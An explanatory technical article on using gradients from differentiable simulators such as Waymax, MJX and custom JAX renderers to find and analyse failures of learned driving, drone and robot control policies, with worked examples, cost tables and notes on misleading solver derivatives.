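# Differentiable simulators for analyzing and stress-testing learned policies

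## What gradients through a simulator offer to someone testing a policy

A differentiable simulator is a program that imitates a physical system, such as a car in traffic or a drone in wind, and returns derivatives along with the outcome of each simulated run. If two cars come within three metres of each other in a driving simulation, an engineer can use these derivatives to learn how much that distance would shrink if the car in front braked a little harder. Engineers mostly use derivatives from simulators to fit models to measurements, design machines and train controllers. A smaller body of research uses them to look for conditions in which existing learned controllers for cars or robots fail, and to work out why.

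### The closed loop and the tester's jobs

A policy is a learned controller, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions. It works in a closed loop with its environment. At each time step, the policy receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The action changes the environment, which then produces the next observation. A rollout is one simulated run of this loop over a fixed number of steps.

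*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) contrasts closed-loop operation with open-loop operation, in which a policy produces one fixed trajectory from an initial observation and gets no further feedback. An open-loop test can miss errors that build up from step to step, and it can count crashes that the policy would have avoided by reacting. The observations are also incomplete, because the ego vehicle (the automated car under test) cannot observe other drivers' intentions and must infer them from the drivers' movements.

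The tester controls the rest of the scenario. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes an adversary that feeds disturbances into the environment and tries to make the system violate a stated safety requirement. These disturbances, or scenario parameters, can be a sequence, such as another car's steering and braking at every step, or fixed conditions, such as road friction.

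A tester's most basic task is to find a failure, which the literature calls falsification. The tester scores each rollout with a number that falls as danger rises, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles, and looks for scenario parameters that push the score below a threshold. One counterexample is enough, so the search need not be exhaustive. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) points out that falsification therefore scales better than verification, which tries to prove that no failure exists, and that it needs far fewer assumptions about the policy's network. However, a search that finds no failure does not by itself prove that none exists.

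A tester who finds a single crash also doesn't yet know how much it matters. If the tester has a probability model of the scenario parameters, built from expert knowledge or traffic data, the next step is to find out how failures are distributed, which failure is most likely, and what the total probability of failing is. JuliaCon's *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a conference talk, describes two aircraft on a collision course, where a run of unlucky sensor errors misleads the avoidance controller. The tester wants to find such a run of errors and estimate how often one would occur.

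Once a failure is found, someone has to explain it. According to a Stanford AI Lab overview of the field, engineers use failure examples to understand a system's flaws and correct them in the next version. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats explainability within the same framework as falsification and failure probability.

### Why testers usually search without derivatives

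Most failure searches treat the system as a black box and use only the outcomes of rollouts. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) lists the optimizers in use, including simulated annealing, evolutionary algorithms, Bayesian optimization and ant colony optimization. All of them propose scenarios, run them, and concentrate later proposals near those that scored as most dangerous.

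Black-box search has a large practical advantage because it doesn't need gradients or access to a system's internals. Driving simulators are often not differentiable, and *KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason black-box optimization prevails in driving tests. The policy may be closed as well. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) treats the Baidu Apollo driving system as a black box and searches using only observed outcomes. In one test of an aircraft collision avoidance system, described by the Stanford AI Lab, the testers could not read the simulator's state and controlled events only through the seed of its random number generator. A company can give outside testers this limited access without exposing its design.

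Black-box search gets harder as scenarios get longer and more detailed. If another car can choose among just five accelerations at each of 20 steps, it has about 95 trillion possible action sequences. A black-box optimizer does not try them all, but it gets only one score from each rollout to guide its search. Hanselmann and colleagues let every adversarial car choose its throttle and steering at every step, so four cars over 20 steps would have 160 scenario parameters. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) report in *RADIUM* that gradient-free methods need more computation and struggle in high-dimensional spaces. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) finds the same difficulty in black-box methods that sample many failures, but adds that gradient-based alternatives require a differentiable simulation, which may not exist. Among derivative-free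 methods, path-planning algorithms, which build up a disturbance sequence piece by piece using the state of the environment, tend to do well in high-dimensional state spaces.

### The derivative of a rollout

With s(t) for the state of the environment at step t, φ for the scenario parameters and π for the policy, a rollout repeats three operations. The notation adapts that of Dawson and colleagues:

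o(t) = R(s(t)), the observation, for instance a rendered image

a(t) = π(o(t)), the policy's action

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), φ), the physics

After T steps a function J turns the states into a score. To differentiate J with respect to φ, the simulator applies the chain rule once per step. Let S(t) stand for the derivative of the state s(t) with respect to φ. If the starting state does not depend on φ, then S(0) = 0 and

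S(t+1) = A(t) S(t) + B(t)

Here B(t) is the immediate effect of the scenario parameters on the next state, and A(t) is the effect of the current state on the next one. A(t) has two parts:

A(t) = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂o)(∂R/∂s)

The term ∂f/∂s describes the direct physical effect of the current state on the next one. For example, a car that is further forward now will be further forward a moment later. The product that follows this term describes the effect through the observation and the policy, because a changed state changes what the policy observes and therefore what it does. Hanselmann and colleagues call the route through the physics alone the direct path and the route that also involves the policy and the renderer the indirect path.

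A constructed example small enough to work by hand shows both. An ego car follows a lead car. The gap between them is g metres and the ego car's speed is v metres per second. The lead car drives at speed u, and one time step lasts one second:

g(t+1) = g(t) + u − v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + k(g(t) − 10), with k = 0.5

The second equation contains the policy, which observes the gap and changes speed in proportion to how far the gap is from 10 metres. Both cars start at 10 m/s with a gap of 10 metres, and the lead car then drops to u = 10 − d. The slowdown d is the only scenario parameter.

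| Seconds elapsed | Gap (m) | Ego speed (m/s) | Gap if the ego car never reacted (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 − d | 10 | 10 − d |
| 2 | 10 − 2d | 10 − 0.5d | 10 − 2d |
| 3 | 10 − 2.5d | 10 − 1.5d | 10 − 3d |

After three steps the gap is 10 − 2.5d, so the cars touch when d = 4, that is, when the lead car slows to 6 m/s. The derivative of the final gap with respect to d is −2.5. Of this, −3 comes along the direct path: for three seconds the lead car covers d metres less per second. The remaining +0.5 comes along the indirect path. The policy observes at the end of the first second that the gap has shrunk by d, takes 0.5d off its speed, and so covers 0.5d metres less in the third second. (It brakes harder still after the second observation, but too late to affect the gap at three seconds.)

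A tester who used the direct path alone would predict a crash at d = 3.33, but the rollout there ends with 1.67 metres to spare. The direct path still points in the right direction, towards a harder slowdown. Hanselmann and colleagues use only this path in their driving tests because it takes less compute.

### Forward and reverse mode

A program can apply the chain rule forwards or backwards in time. Forward mode updates S(t) alongside the simulation. In the example, the sensitivity of the gap to d is 0, −1, −2 and then −2.5, matching the coefficients in the table. Reverse mode starts from the final score and works backwards, computing at each step how much a small change in the state would alter the score. An extra metre of gap at two or three seconds adds one metre to the score, but an extra metre at one second adds only half a metre, because the policy responds to the extra room by speeding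 up. The lead car's slowdown removes d metres at each of these moments, so the sensitivity of the score to d is −(0.5 + 1 + 1) = −2.5, as in forward mode.

The backward sweep gives more information than the forward one. If the lead car slows by different amounts d₁, d₂ and d₃ in the three seconds, the same three weights give the final gap as 10 − 0.5d₁ − d₂ − d₃. Braking in the first second reduces the final gap half as much as later braking, since the policy has time to react. Continuing the sweep back to the start also gives the effect of the initial gap, which is −0.5. A car that begins one metre further back ends up half a metre closer because the policy overcorrects, which a tester might well want to investigate.

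Forward mode needs a separate sensitivity calculation for each parameter. *Same Physics, Different Gradients*, a survey of differentiable physics simulation by Shu, Huang and colleagues (2026), puts the computation at roughly one simulation per parameter, with no need to store the rollout's history. The computation for reverse mode does not grow with the number of parameters, but it requires the rollout's states in reverse order, so the program must store the trajectory or recompute it. A common compromise, checkpointing, stores only some of the states and reruns the stretches between them. For a rollout of 10,000 steps, a program can keep about 100 states if it does a fixed number of extra forward runs. A tester with one danger score and 160 scenario parameters will normally choose reverse mode.

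### First-order and zeroth-order gradients

A gradient that comes from differentiating through the rollout is a first-order gradient. It is also possible to estimate a gradient from outcomes alone, and Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022), in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, set out the two kinds side by side. Applied to scenario parameters, the zeroth-order estimate works as follows. The tester adds random noise w with standard deviation σ to φ, reruns the simulation, multiplies the change in the score by w/σ², and averages over many such runs:

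estimated gradient = average of [J(φ + w) − J(φ)] w / σ²

The average moves toward perturbations that raise the score and away from those that lower it. In the car example, with Gaussian noise, the estimate has the correct mean of −2.5. Its standard deviation is about 3.5 for a single sample and about 0.35 for an average over 100 samples, which is accurate enough for a search.

The estimate gets noisier as the number of parameters grows. For a score that depends linearly on p parameters, the variance of one sample is p + 1 times the squared length of the gradient. With 160 parameters, an average over 100 rollouts has a typical error about 1.3 times as long as the gradient. Changing one parameter at a time is more efficient when the simulator has no noise, but it still takes 161 rollouts, while reverse mode takes one rollout and one backward sweep.

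Optimization theory also favors using gradients. According to *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), for smooth, strongly convex functions, which have a single minimum, the best zeroth-order method takes about P times as much computation as the best first-order method, where P is the number of parameters. In other settings the factor can be √P. This advantage depends on gradients taking little computation. According to *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (2013), gradients would save nothing if each component took as much computation as one function evaluation. Reverse mode avoids this by computing all the components with roughly the computation needed for one evaluation.

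These results apply only loosely to crash searches, which are generally non-convex with many local minima. Much of the theory also assumes noisy scores, while a deterministic simulator returns exact ones. Even for convex problems, the evidence that the dimension penalty is unavoidable with exact values is limited, according to *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (2026). For non-convex problems, *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) notes that the known limits treat dimension and accuracy separately rather than in one bound. The support for using gradients in testing is therefore more experimental than theoretical.

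### Testing a policy and training one

Most work with differentiable simulators changes the policy. In the car example, the final gap is 10 − (3 − k)d, so its derivative with respect to k is d. At d = 4, raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 turns the crash into a gap of 0.4 metres. Adjusting k in this way is training the policy, whereas a tester keeps k fixed and adjusts d. Dawson and colleagues make the same distinction between predicting failures, where the policy's parameters stay fixed, and repairing them.

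Most of the literature uses simulator gradients to train policies. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) passes the gradient of a reward through a model of a quadrotor drone, its observations and its policy network. In driving, *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) compares the simulated next state with a recorded expert's and sends the gradient of the error back through the simulator into the policy. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025) takes a similar approach to tasks that engineers specify in formal logic. The applications chapter of Shu and colleagues' survey covers system identification, control and policy learning, design, animation and rendering, but has no section on testing learned policies.

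Much of what researchers know about simulator gradients comes from training policies, and it applies to testing them if used with care. Both uses rely on the chain rule, and many of the same problems arise. Those problems are harder to notice in testing. An engineer can tell that a poor gradient has spoiled a training run because the policy performs badly, but a failure search spoiled by a poor gradient finds no failures, which is the same result a safe policy would give.

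Even a perfect derivative is not enough to establish that a policy is safe. Dawson and colleagues observe that following a gradient uphill typically yields a single counterexample, which may be only locally the worst. The derivative also doesn't measure how likely a scenario is. Suppose the lead car's slowdowns follow an exponential distribution. The probability of one large enough to cause a crash (d ≥ 4) is about 1.8% if they average 1 m/s and about 0.03% if they average 0.5 m/s, but the derivative is −2.5 in both cases. And if the real car's brakes respond one second later than the simulated ones, the derivative becomes −3 and the crash comes at d = 3.33, which no calculation inside the original simulator would reveal. A safety claim covers all the conditions the policy is likely to meet in the world, so testers need evidence of how far local information about a model can support it.

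## Choosing a simulator and deciding what to differentiate

A failure search can find only failures that its simulator can produce, so a tester first has to decide which physics to include. Dawson and colleagues name loose cables and dropped data packets as faults that their simulator would never show. A tester can differentiate an outcome with respect to road friction only if friction appears in the simulator's equations. The tester then decides what the policy will observe, which parts of the loop should carry gradients, and how much time and memory to allow for computing those gradients.

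### Waymax and its vehicle model

Much of the recent driving research with differentiable simulators uses Waymax, a simulator from researchers at Waymo and Google DeepMind (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023). It is written in JAX, a numerical library that can differentiate programs automatically. Each scenario is based on a nine-second recording of real traffic. The first second sets the starting state, and the simulation then runs for 80 steps of a tenth of a second each.

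The state contains the position, heading, velocity and size of up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, along with the colors of the traffic lights. The simulator stores road edges and lane boundaries as a fixed set of points. The user decides how much of this the policy observes. By default, the policy receives the other road users' positions relative to itself and a sample of nearby road points.

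Users can also choose how vehicles move. In the simpler "delta" model, an action is just a change in position and heading. In the "bicycle" model, it is an acceleration a and a steering curvature κ (one divided by the turning radius). For a vehicle with speed v and heading θ, and a time step Δt, the update is:

x′ = x + v cos(θ) Δt + ½ a cos(θ) Δt²

θ′ = θ + κ (v Δt + ½ a Δt²)

v′ = v + a Δt

The equation for y is the same as for x, with a sine in place of the cosine. These functions are smooth, and some of their derivatives are easy to work out by hand. On a straight road, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during a single step moves the car 0.005 metres further in that step and leaves it 0.1 m/s faster. After 20 steps, the car is 0.195 metres further along if the extra acceleration came in the first step, but only 0.005 metres if it came in the last. Steering in the last step has no effect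 on the final position, because κ changes only the heading. The derivative there is exactly zero because of the update rule, so it tells a tester nothing about the policy.

Waymax's equations leave out mass, tire slip, road friction and any delay between a command and the car's response. Vehicles are rectangles seen from above, and a crash is an overlap between two of them, with no contact forces. Waymax can therefore show that a policy pulls out in front of another car, but not that the car would skid on a wet bend.

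The result also depends on how the other road users behave. They can replay their recorded motion or follow the intelligent driver model, a rule that slows a car down for whatever is directly in front of it. Fu and colleagues trained one policy among cars that followed this rule. The policy collided in 6.5% of scenarios with such cars and in 25.15% with cars that replayed the recordings. Replayed cars ignore the ego car, so the derivative of their motion with respect to its actions is zero. To search over another car's behavior, a tester can instead control that car directly and treat its acceleration and steering as scenario parameters.

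### Turning yes-or-no metrics into scores

Gradients pass through Waymax's dynamics, but not through most of its safety metrics. The collision, off-road and off-route metrics are binary, so a small change in the scenario usually leaves them unchanged, and their derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Researchers have tried two replacements for these metrics.

Nachkov, Paudel and colleagues (2025), in *Dream to Drive*, an earlier version of the paper on analytic world models, replace each rectangle with a two-dimensional bell curve. Its standard deviations are one fifth of the vehicle's width and length. The collision score is the overlap between two curves, which for identical cars in line with each other is proportional to

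exp(−25 d² / 4L²)

where d is the distance between their centers and L is their length. When the cars touch, the score is about 0.2% of its maximum. For cars 4.5 metres long with a three-metre gap between them, it is about 0.000003% of the maximum, so its gradient is nearly useless for starting a search from a safe scenario. A tester could use the logarithm of the overlap, which changes with the square of the distance and does not flatten out, or differentiate the distance between the rectangles directly.

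Gaussian overlap also applies only to collisions between road users. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tested its policy in Waymax without derivatives and examined 56 of the policy's failures. In 18% of them, the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it. In another 14%, the car turned away from the edge so sharply that its rear end hit the edge. A search that scored only vehicle overlap would not target these failures.

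In *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Zaech and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to predict whether Waymax would report a collision or an off-road event, then differentiate the predicted probability. The network is a surrogate model, a differentiable stand-in for a component that has no derivative. Their method, Differentiable Simulation for Search, samples several possible futures from a learned driving policy and improves the ego car's actions in each with a gradient step. It then averages the actions, giving more weight to the better futures. With eight futures of ten steps each, it takes 4.1 seconds to process a nine-second scenario on one graphics card.

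The gradients from this classifier helped only modestly. With a single imagined future, they lowered the share of scenarios with a collision from 13.8% to 13.5%. With four futures, they lowered it from 6.2% to 5.1%, so most of the improvement came from trying several futures. Gradients helped much more in a separate tracking task, where the loss was the squared distance to a recorded path. They reduced the average position error from 2.98 metres to 0.46 metres without any sampling. Both tasks used the same simulator, which suggests that the choice of score can matter as much as the dynamics.

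Both papers use gradients to help the ego car drive, not to test a policy. The search method plans the ego car's actions. The work on analytic world models trains networks that predict the next state, choose a state to aim for, or estimate the state in which a given action would have been right. It uses the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one (∂f/∂s in the notation above), whereas earlier training work in Waymax relied on the derivative with respect to the action (∂f/∂a). A tester needs both derivatives, but would use them to compute gradients with respect to the other cars' actions. This requires no new derivatives of the dynamics, because the same equations move every car.

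By default, Waymax clips actions that exceed a limit, so the derivative beyond that limit is zero. Nachkov and colleagues turned clipping off to train a planner and back on to evaluate it. A tester can also turn clipping off while searching for failures, but then needs to rerun every failure with it on, because some may depend on a car braking harder than is physically possible.

*Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation* (2024) cuts the gradient between time steps to reduce the computation needed for training. This is reasonable when every step has its own recorded target. But if the score depends only on the end of the rollout, the cut removes all delayed effects. In the earlier two-car example, the derivative of the final gap would be −1 instead of −2.5, because only the last second of the lead car's slowdown would count.

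### Physics engines for robots

A simulator for a robot that walks or grasps objects must model contact forces. Many physics engines compute these forces with an iterative solver that runs at every time step. The backward pass can differentiate each solver iteration, but it then needs the intermediate values from all of them, which is 50,000 sets of values for 1,000 time steps with 50 iterations each.

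The alternative is to differentiate the equation that the solver is trying to solve. If g(s′, s, φ) = 0 defines the next state s′, then, with the current state s held fixed,

∂s′/∂φ = −(∂g/∂s′)⁻¹ ∂g/∂φ

The iterations don't appear in this formula, so the program needs only about 1,000 sets of values. Dawson and colleagues recommend the formula for dynamics of this kind because differentiating through the solver's iterations usually gives poor gradients. The formula's accuracy depends on how closely the solver has converged.

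The table compares the main engines for robots. It draws mostly on the November 2026 survey by Shu and colleagues, with the entries for MuJoCo and Newton updated from the developers' documentation.

| System | How it builds the backward pass | What it keeps in memory | Current limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brax | JAX differentiates the simulation code | Intermediate values, or fewer with recomputation | Simple rigid-body physics |
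| MuJoCo XLA (MJX) | JAX differentiates the simulation code | Intermediate states for every step | Slower than MuJoCo Warp in complex scenes |
| MuJoCo Warp | None | Not applicable | No derivatives |
| Warp | A compiler generates derivative code | A record of the operations and their data | A programming framework, not a complete robot simulator |
| Newton | Warp generates derivatives for some solvers | Depends on the solver | Basic support in two solvers |
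| Genesis | A compiler generates derivative code | Saved states and derivative data | Sources disagree on coverage |
| Nimble | Hand-derived formulas for contact | Derivatives for each step, no solver iterations | Runs on CPUs only |
| Dojo | Differentiates a relaxed form of the contact equations | States and derivative data for each step, no solver iterations | Gradients belong to the relaxed problem |

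MuJoCo, a popular robot simulator, has several versions, and it is easy to pick one without gradients by mistake. According to MuJoCo's documentation, MuJoCo Warp handles scenes with many objects better than MJX, but only MJX is differentiable. As of July 2026, the developers were still considering adding derivatives to MuJoCo Warp. MJX gradients have difficulties at contact. Paulus, Geist and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* that MuJoCo softens contacts to make gradients possible, and that realistic hard contacts require stiff solver settings.

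The Newton engine lets users choose among several solvers. NVIDIA advertises it as differentiable on its *Newton Physics* page without naming a solver. Newton's documentation lists "basic" support for differentiability in the Featherstone and semi-implicit solvers, meaning the developers supply several examples that use their gradients. Shu and colleagues list MuJoCo Warp, another of Newton's solvers, as not differentiable, so a tester who selects it gets a simulation without derivatives.

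Genesis is harder to classify. According to the *Differentiable Simulation* page of its official documentation, gradients can pass through the whole physics engine, and the page's first example turns on gradient tracking for a robot. But Shu and colleagues list only the material point method as differentiable, and engineers mainly use that method for deformable materials. The documentation may be more current than the survey, or its claim may be too broad, so a tester should try a small derivative calculation with the actual robot and solver before building a search around them.

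### Simulating what the policy sees

Fu and colleagues left sensors out of Waymax because they considered driving policies mainly a problem of behavior rather than perception. A policy in Waymax receives the true positions of other road users, so it can't overlook a pedestrian in low sunlight. A policy that takes camera images can't run there without an added renderer, a program that turns the simulated scene into an image. Simulators such as CARLA produce realistic images, but Dawson and colleagues could not use CARLA because they needed gradients.

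They wrote their own simulator and renderer in JAX instead. It describes each object by a signed distance function, which gives the distance from any point to the object's surface and is negative inside it. For every pixel, the renderer follows a ray until it meets a surface, then uses implicit differentiation, as in the formula above, to calculate how that point moves when the scene changes. They tested driving, drone and grasping policies on the resulting color and depth images.

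Occlusion is the main difficulty. When an obstacle moves slightly, a pixel at its edge can jump from the obstacle's color to the background's, and an ordinary derivative misses the jump. Dawson and colleagues blurred the scene and rounded off the shapes to make such changes gradual. This smoothing reduced the problem, but an existing gradient-based method for finding and repairing failures still did no better on their camera tasks than a gradient-free one. They suspect that poor gradients from the renderer were the cause. If the robot also touches things, the gradient has to pass through contact as well as occlusion. Shu and colleagues know of no systematic study of the two together.

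### When a component has no derivative

The simplest remedy is to stop the gradient at the component, so that the backward pass treats its output as a constant. Hanselmann and colleagues use only the direct path, which stops the gradient at both the policy and the renderer, although the rollout still includes them. But if the gradient stops at the renderer, any scenario parameter that acts only through the image, such as fog or the color of a truck, has a derivative of zero, so the search will never change it, even if a white truck against a bright sky would cause a crash.

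Stopping the gradient can also reverse its sign. In the two-car example, the derivative of the final gap with respect to the initial gap is −0.5, but the direct path alone gives +1. A tester following the direct path would start the ego car closer to the lead car, which makes the scenario safer.

A second option is a surrogate model. It's safest to run the original component in the rollout and use the surrogate only for the backward pass. Any failure found is then a failure in the original simulator, although an inaccurate surrogate may misdirect the search. If the surrogate also replaces the component in the rollout, the tester will miss failures that the surrogate did not learn to reproduce. Dawson and colleagues object to surrogates of the whole system for this reason, since it is hard to include enough rare failures in the training data.

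For camera policies, a differentiable renderer lets gradients pass through the image, so a search can adjust an obstacle's position or the lighting based on how the policy responds. However, the search can only find visual failures caused by effects the renderer simulates, so a basic renderer without lens glare or rain will miss failures caused by either. Dawson and colleagues hoped to move to photorealistic differentiable renderers such as Mitsuba, but in 2024 they still found these hard to combine with machine-learning software.

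The policy can also block the gradient. A tester may well face a policy with discrete actions, since these can perform better than continuous ones. In Fu and colleagues' benchmark, an imitation policy that chose from a fixed list of accelerations and steering angles collided in 4.6% of scenarios, compared with 11.2% for a version with continuous actions. If a discrete policy always takes the highest-scoring option, a small change in its observation usually leaves the action unchanged, so the indirect path carries no gradient. The tester can still use the direct path, or differentiate a probability-weighted average of the actions as a surrogate.

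### Choices that no gradient reaches

Some of the most important features of a traffic scenario are discrete. A light is red or green, a car pulls out or stays put, and a junction has three arms or four. The rollout has no derivative with respect to these features because they have no intermediate values. The time at which a light changes is continuous, but it can also be a problem. If the simulator checks the light every tenth of a second, moving the change from 3.02 to 3.08 seconds doesn't affect the rollout, so the derivative is zero.

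The most reliable approach is to choose the discrete features first and run a separate gradient search for each combination, because searching one combination doesn't test the others. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three light settings, eight cars that might cause trouble and ten road layouts already require 240 searches. With more combinations than that, a black-box method can pick promising ones while gradients adjust speeds and positions within each.

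Alternatively, the tester can make the choice gradual. *PRISMA* (2026), which fits simulated car trips to recorded data, describes the standard technique. A smooth sigmoid curve replaces each yes-or-no condition, and a softmax, which assigns a weight to every option, replaces each choice among several. *Ultra-fast Traffic Nowcasting and Control via Differentiable Agent-based Simulation* (2026) uses differentiable versions of route choice and merging to forecast and control traffic.

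*End-to-end differentiable network traffic simulation with dynamic route choice* (2026) warns that such approximations might introduce unpredictable errors, which matter a great deal in a safety test. If the tester wants to know which of three cars should brake, the search may return a scenario where each brakes a third as hard. That is physically possible but doesn't show which car should brake. The search may also return a traffic light that is 40% red, which is impossible and which the policy has never seen. The tester has to round every such result to a real choice and run it again, and the failure may then disappear.

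### What gradients cost in time and memory

Dawson and colleagues timed rollouts with and without differentiation for every task in *RADIUM*, averaging over 100 trials.

| Task | Ordinary rollout | With differentiation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid, small | 1.22 ms | 1.65 ms | 1.4 |
| Power grid, large | 10.7 ms | 13.6 ms | 1.3 |
| Drone formation, 5 drones | 32.6 ms | 54.3 ms | 1.7 |
| Drone formation, 10 drones | 628 ms | 714 ms | 1.1 |
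| Search, small | 1.47 ms | 3.58 ms | 2.4 |
| Search, large | 4.61 ms | 10.7 ms | 2.3 |
| Highway driving, camera | 0.70 s | 1.72 s | 2.5 |
| Intersection driving, camera | 2.22 s | 6.65 s | 3.0 |
| Drone, static obstacles, camera | 0.39 s | 1.77 s | 4.5 |
| Drone, moving obstacles, camera | 0.39 s | 1.83 s | 4.7 |
| Grasping, camera | 4.5 ms | 4.9 ms | 1.1 |

The ratios for the fastest tasks are rough. In the small search task, for instance, the standard deviation of the ordinary rollout time was about three times the average. The camera timings varied much less. The camera tasks other than grasping took 2.5 to 4.7 times as long with differentiation.

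Whether differentiation is worth the computing time depends on the number of scenario parameters. The five-drone formation task has 1,280, which describe the wind. Estimating the gradient by changing one parameter at a time would take about 42 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for differentiation. In the intersection task, which has 30 parameters, it would take 69 seconds instead of 6.65. In the drone task with static obstacles, which has only 12, it would take about 5 seconds instead of 1.8. A black-box search doesn't need a full gradient, so a tester could instead use those 1.8 seconds to run four ordinary rollouts in different conditions.

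Memory can be a tighter limit than time. *Open-DiffLoco* (Opat, 2026) used gradients from MJX to train a four-legged robot to walk. Memory use grows with the number of parallel simulations times the number of steps, because the program keeps the intermediate states of every simulation. Training used less than 6 GB on one graphics card, but the method differentiates only through short stretches. The longest in the main comparison was 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds if each step is one control action. Tracing a fall back through ten seconds of walking would require differentiating through 500 control actions and 2,500 physics steps.

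Opat's results also show why testers should compare methods by elapsed time as well as by number of rollouts. The gradient-based methods needed about a hundredth as many simulation steps as a standard gradient-free method, but each step took longer to process, and highly optimized gradient-free software finished training sooner.

In driving, vehicle states take up little memory. Five numbers for each of 128 road users over 80 steps come to about 0.2 MB. A single 256-by-256-pixel image with color and depth takes about 1 MB at the same precision, before counting the intermediate values in the renderer and the policy network. Most of the memory for a camera policy is therefore likely to go to images and network calculations, and stopping the gradient at the renderer saves much of it.

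Checkpointing lets a tester keep the full gradient with less memory by recomputing some of the states. According to Shu and colleagues, the number of stored states can grow only logarithmically with the rollout's length if the number of extra forward runs also grows logarithmically. A specialized backward pass can also save memory. In one soft-body benchmark, a hand-derived version used 71 times less memory than automatic differentiation of every solver iteration.

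Checkpointing works only if the recomputed stretch matches the original. Graphics cards sometimes add numbers in a different order between runs, which changes the rounding. A policy that draws random numbers will also act differently unless the program reuses them. In a rollout with many contacts, a tiny difference can grow until the gradient belongs to a different trajectory from the one that failed. Testers should reuse the same random numbers, use deterministic arithmetic where the software allows it, and confirm that the replayed states match the stored ones.

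## Checking that the simulator returns the right derivative

A backward pass can replay a failed rollout exactly and still return a derivative that misleads the tester. Simulators approximate continuous physics with an equation for each time step, and many solve that equation only roughly. The physics, the equation and the rough solution each have a different derivative, and these can differ in size and even sign.

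### Three derivatives for one simulation

Shu and colleagues classify simulators by the derivative they aim for. The program derivative describes the arithmetic that actually ran, even if the solver stopped early. The equation derivative describes the exact solution that the solver was approaching. The continuous derivative describes the laws of motion before anyone divided time into steps. (Their own terms are the executed computation, the converged equation and the continuous dynamics.)

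A small example shows how the program and equation derivatives can disagree. Suppose that in each time step the simulator must solve s = θ − 0.5s for s. The exact solution is 2θ/3, so the equation derivative with respect to θ is 0.67. A simple solver starts from s = 0 and repeatedly puts its latest value into the right-hand side, which gives θ, then 0.5θ, then 0.75θ. If it stops after one pass, the program derivative is 1. Two engines that simulate the same physics without bugs can therefore return different derivatives. An engine that differentiates the solver's passes will return 1, and an engine that uses the implicit formula from the previous section will return 0.67.

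A failure search usually needs the program derivative, because it next reruns the same program with slightly different inputs. The continuous derivative matters more for conclusions about the physical system. In a driving simulator such as Waymax, the two derivatives are the same, because the simulator evaluates its bicycle equations directly and has no solver that could stop early. They differ mostly in engines for robots and soft objects.

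Automatic differentiation can also return a wrong value at isolated points. Neural networks often use the function ReLU(x), which equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Software commonly sets its derivative at x = 0 to 0. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1 everywhere, but automatic differentiation returns 0 at x = 0. A search that starts with every disturbance at exactly zero could land on such a point, so it's safer to start from small random values.

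### When the solver stops early

Shu and colleagues measured the gap between the program and equation derivatives on a system small enough for them to derive the program derivative by hand. The system is a chain of 24 point masses, with a spring between each pair of neighbors, that moves under gravity in time steps of 1/60 second. In each step, the solver sweeps along the chain and adjusts one mass at a time. The parameters are the 23 spring stiffnesses, and the loss is the squared distance between the chain and a target shape. They compared the directions of two gradients using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

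Real-time simulators of soft objects run about one to ten sweeps per step. In this range, with the stiffest springs, the cosine between the two gradients fell to between 0.1 and 0.3, an angle of 73 to 84 degrees. The gradients agreed only after hundreds of sweeps. Springs a tenth as stiff needed a few dozen sweeps, and soft springs needed two. An engineer who checks gradients only on a soft test object can therefore miss the disagreement.

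They then measured how much worse an optimizer does when it follows the wrong direction. They used each gradient in turn to fit the spring stiffnesses of a 16-mass chain over 12 time steps, with 120 steps of gradient descent per fit, and repeated the comparison on 40 random problems. The target shape was produced by the same solver with the same number of sweeps, was produced by a solver run to convergence, or was one that no choice of stiffnesses can produce under gravity. The table gives the median final loss as a percentage of the initial loss.

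| Sweeps | Same solver: program | Same solver: equation | Converged solver: program | Converged solver: equation | Unreachable shape: program | Unreachable shape: equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 11 | 15 | 97 | 0.08 | 47 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.37 | 89 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 46 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
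| 32 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

When the same solver had produced the target, using the equation derivative barely harmed the fit at two or more sweeps, even though the median cosine at two sweeps was only 0.51. When a converged solver had produced the target, the same kind of error ruined the fit at up to four sweeps. Shu and colleagues suggest that the equation derivative is good enough if the simulator can match the target at the parameters the fit is approaching. It is misleading if the fit has to compensate for the solver's own error.

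Every step in these fits had the same length, so the results compare only the directions of the gradients. The ranking might be different with an optimizer that also uses the gradient's length.

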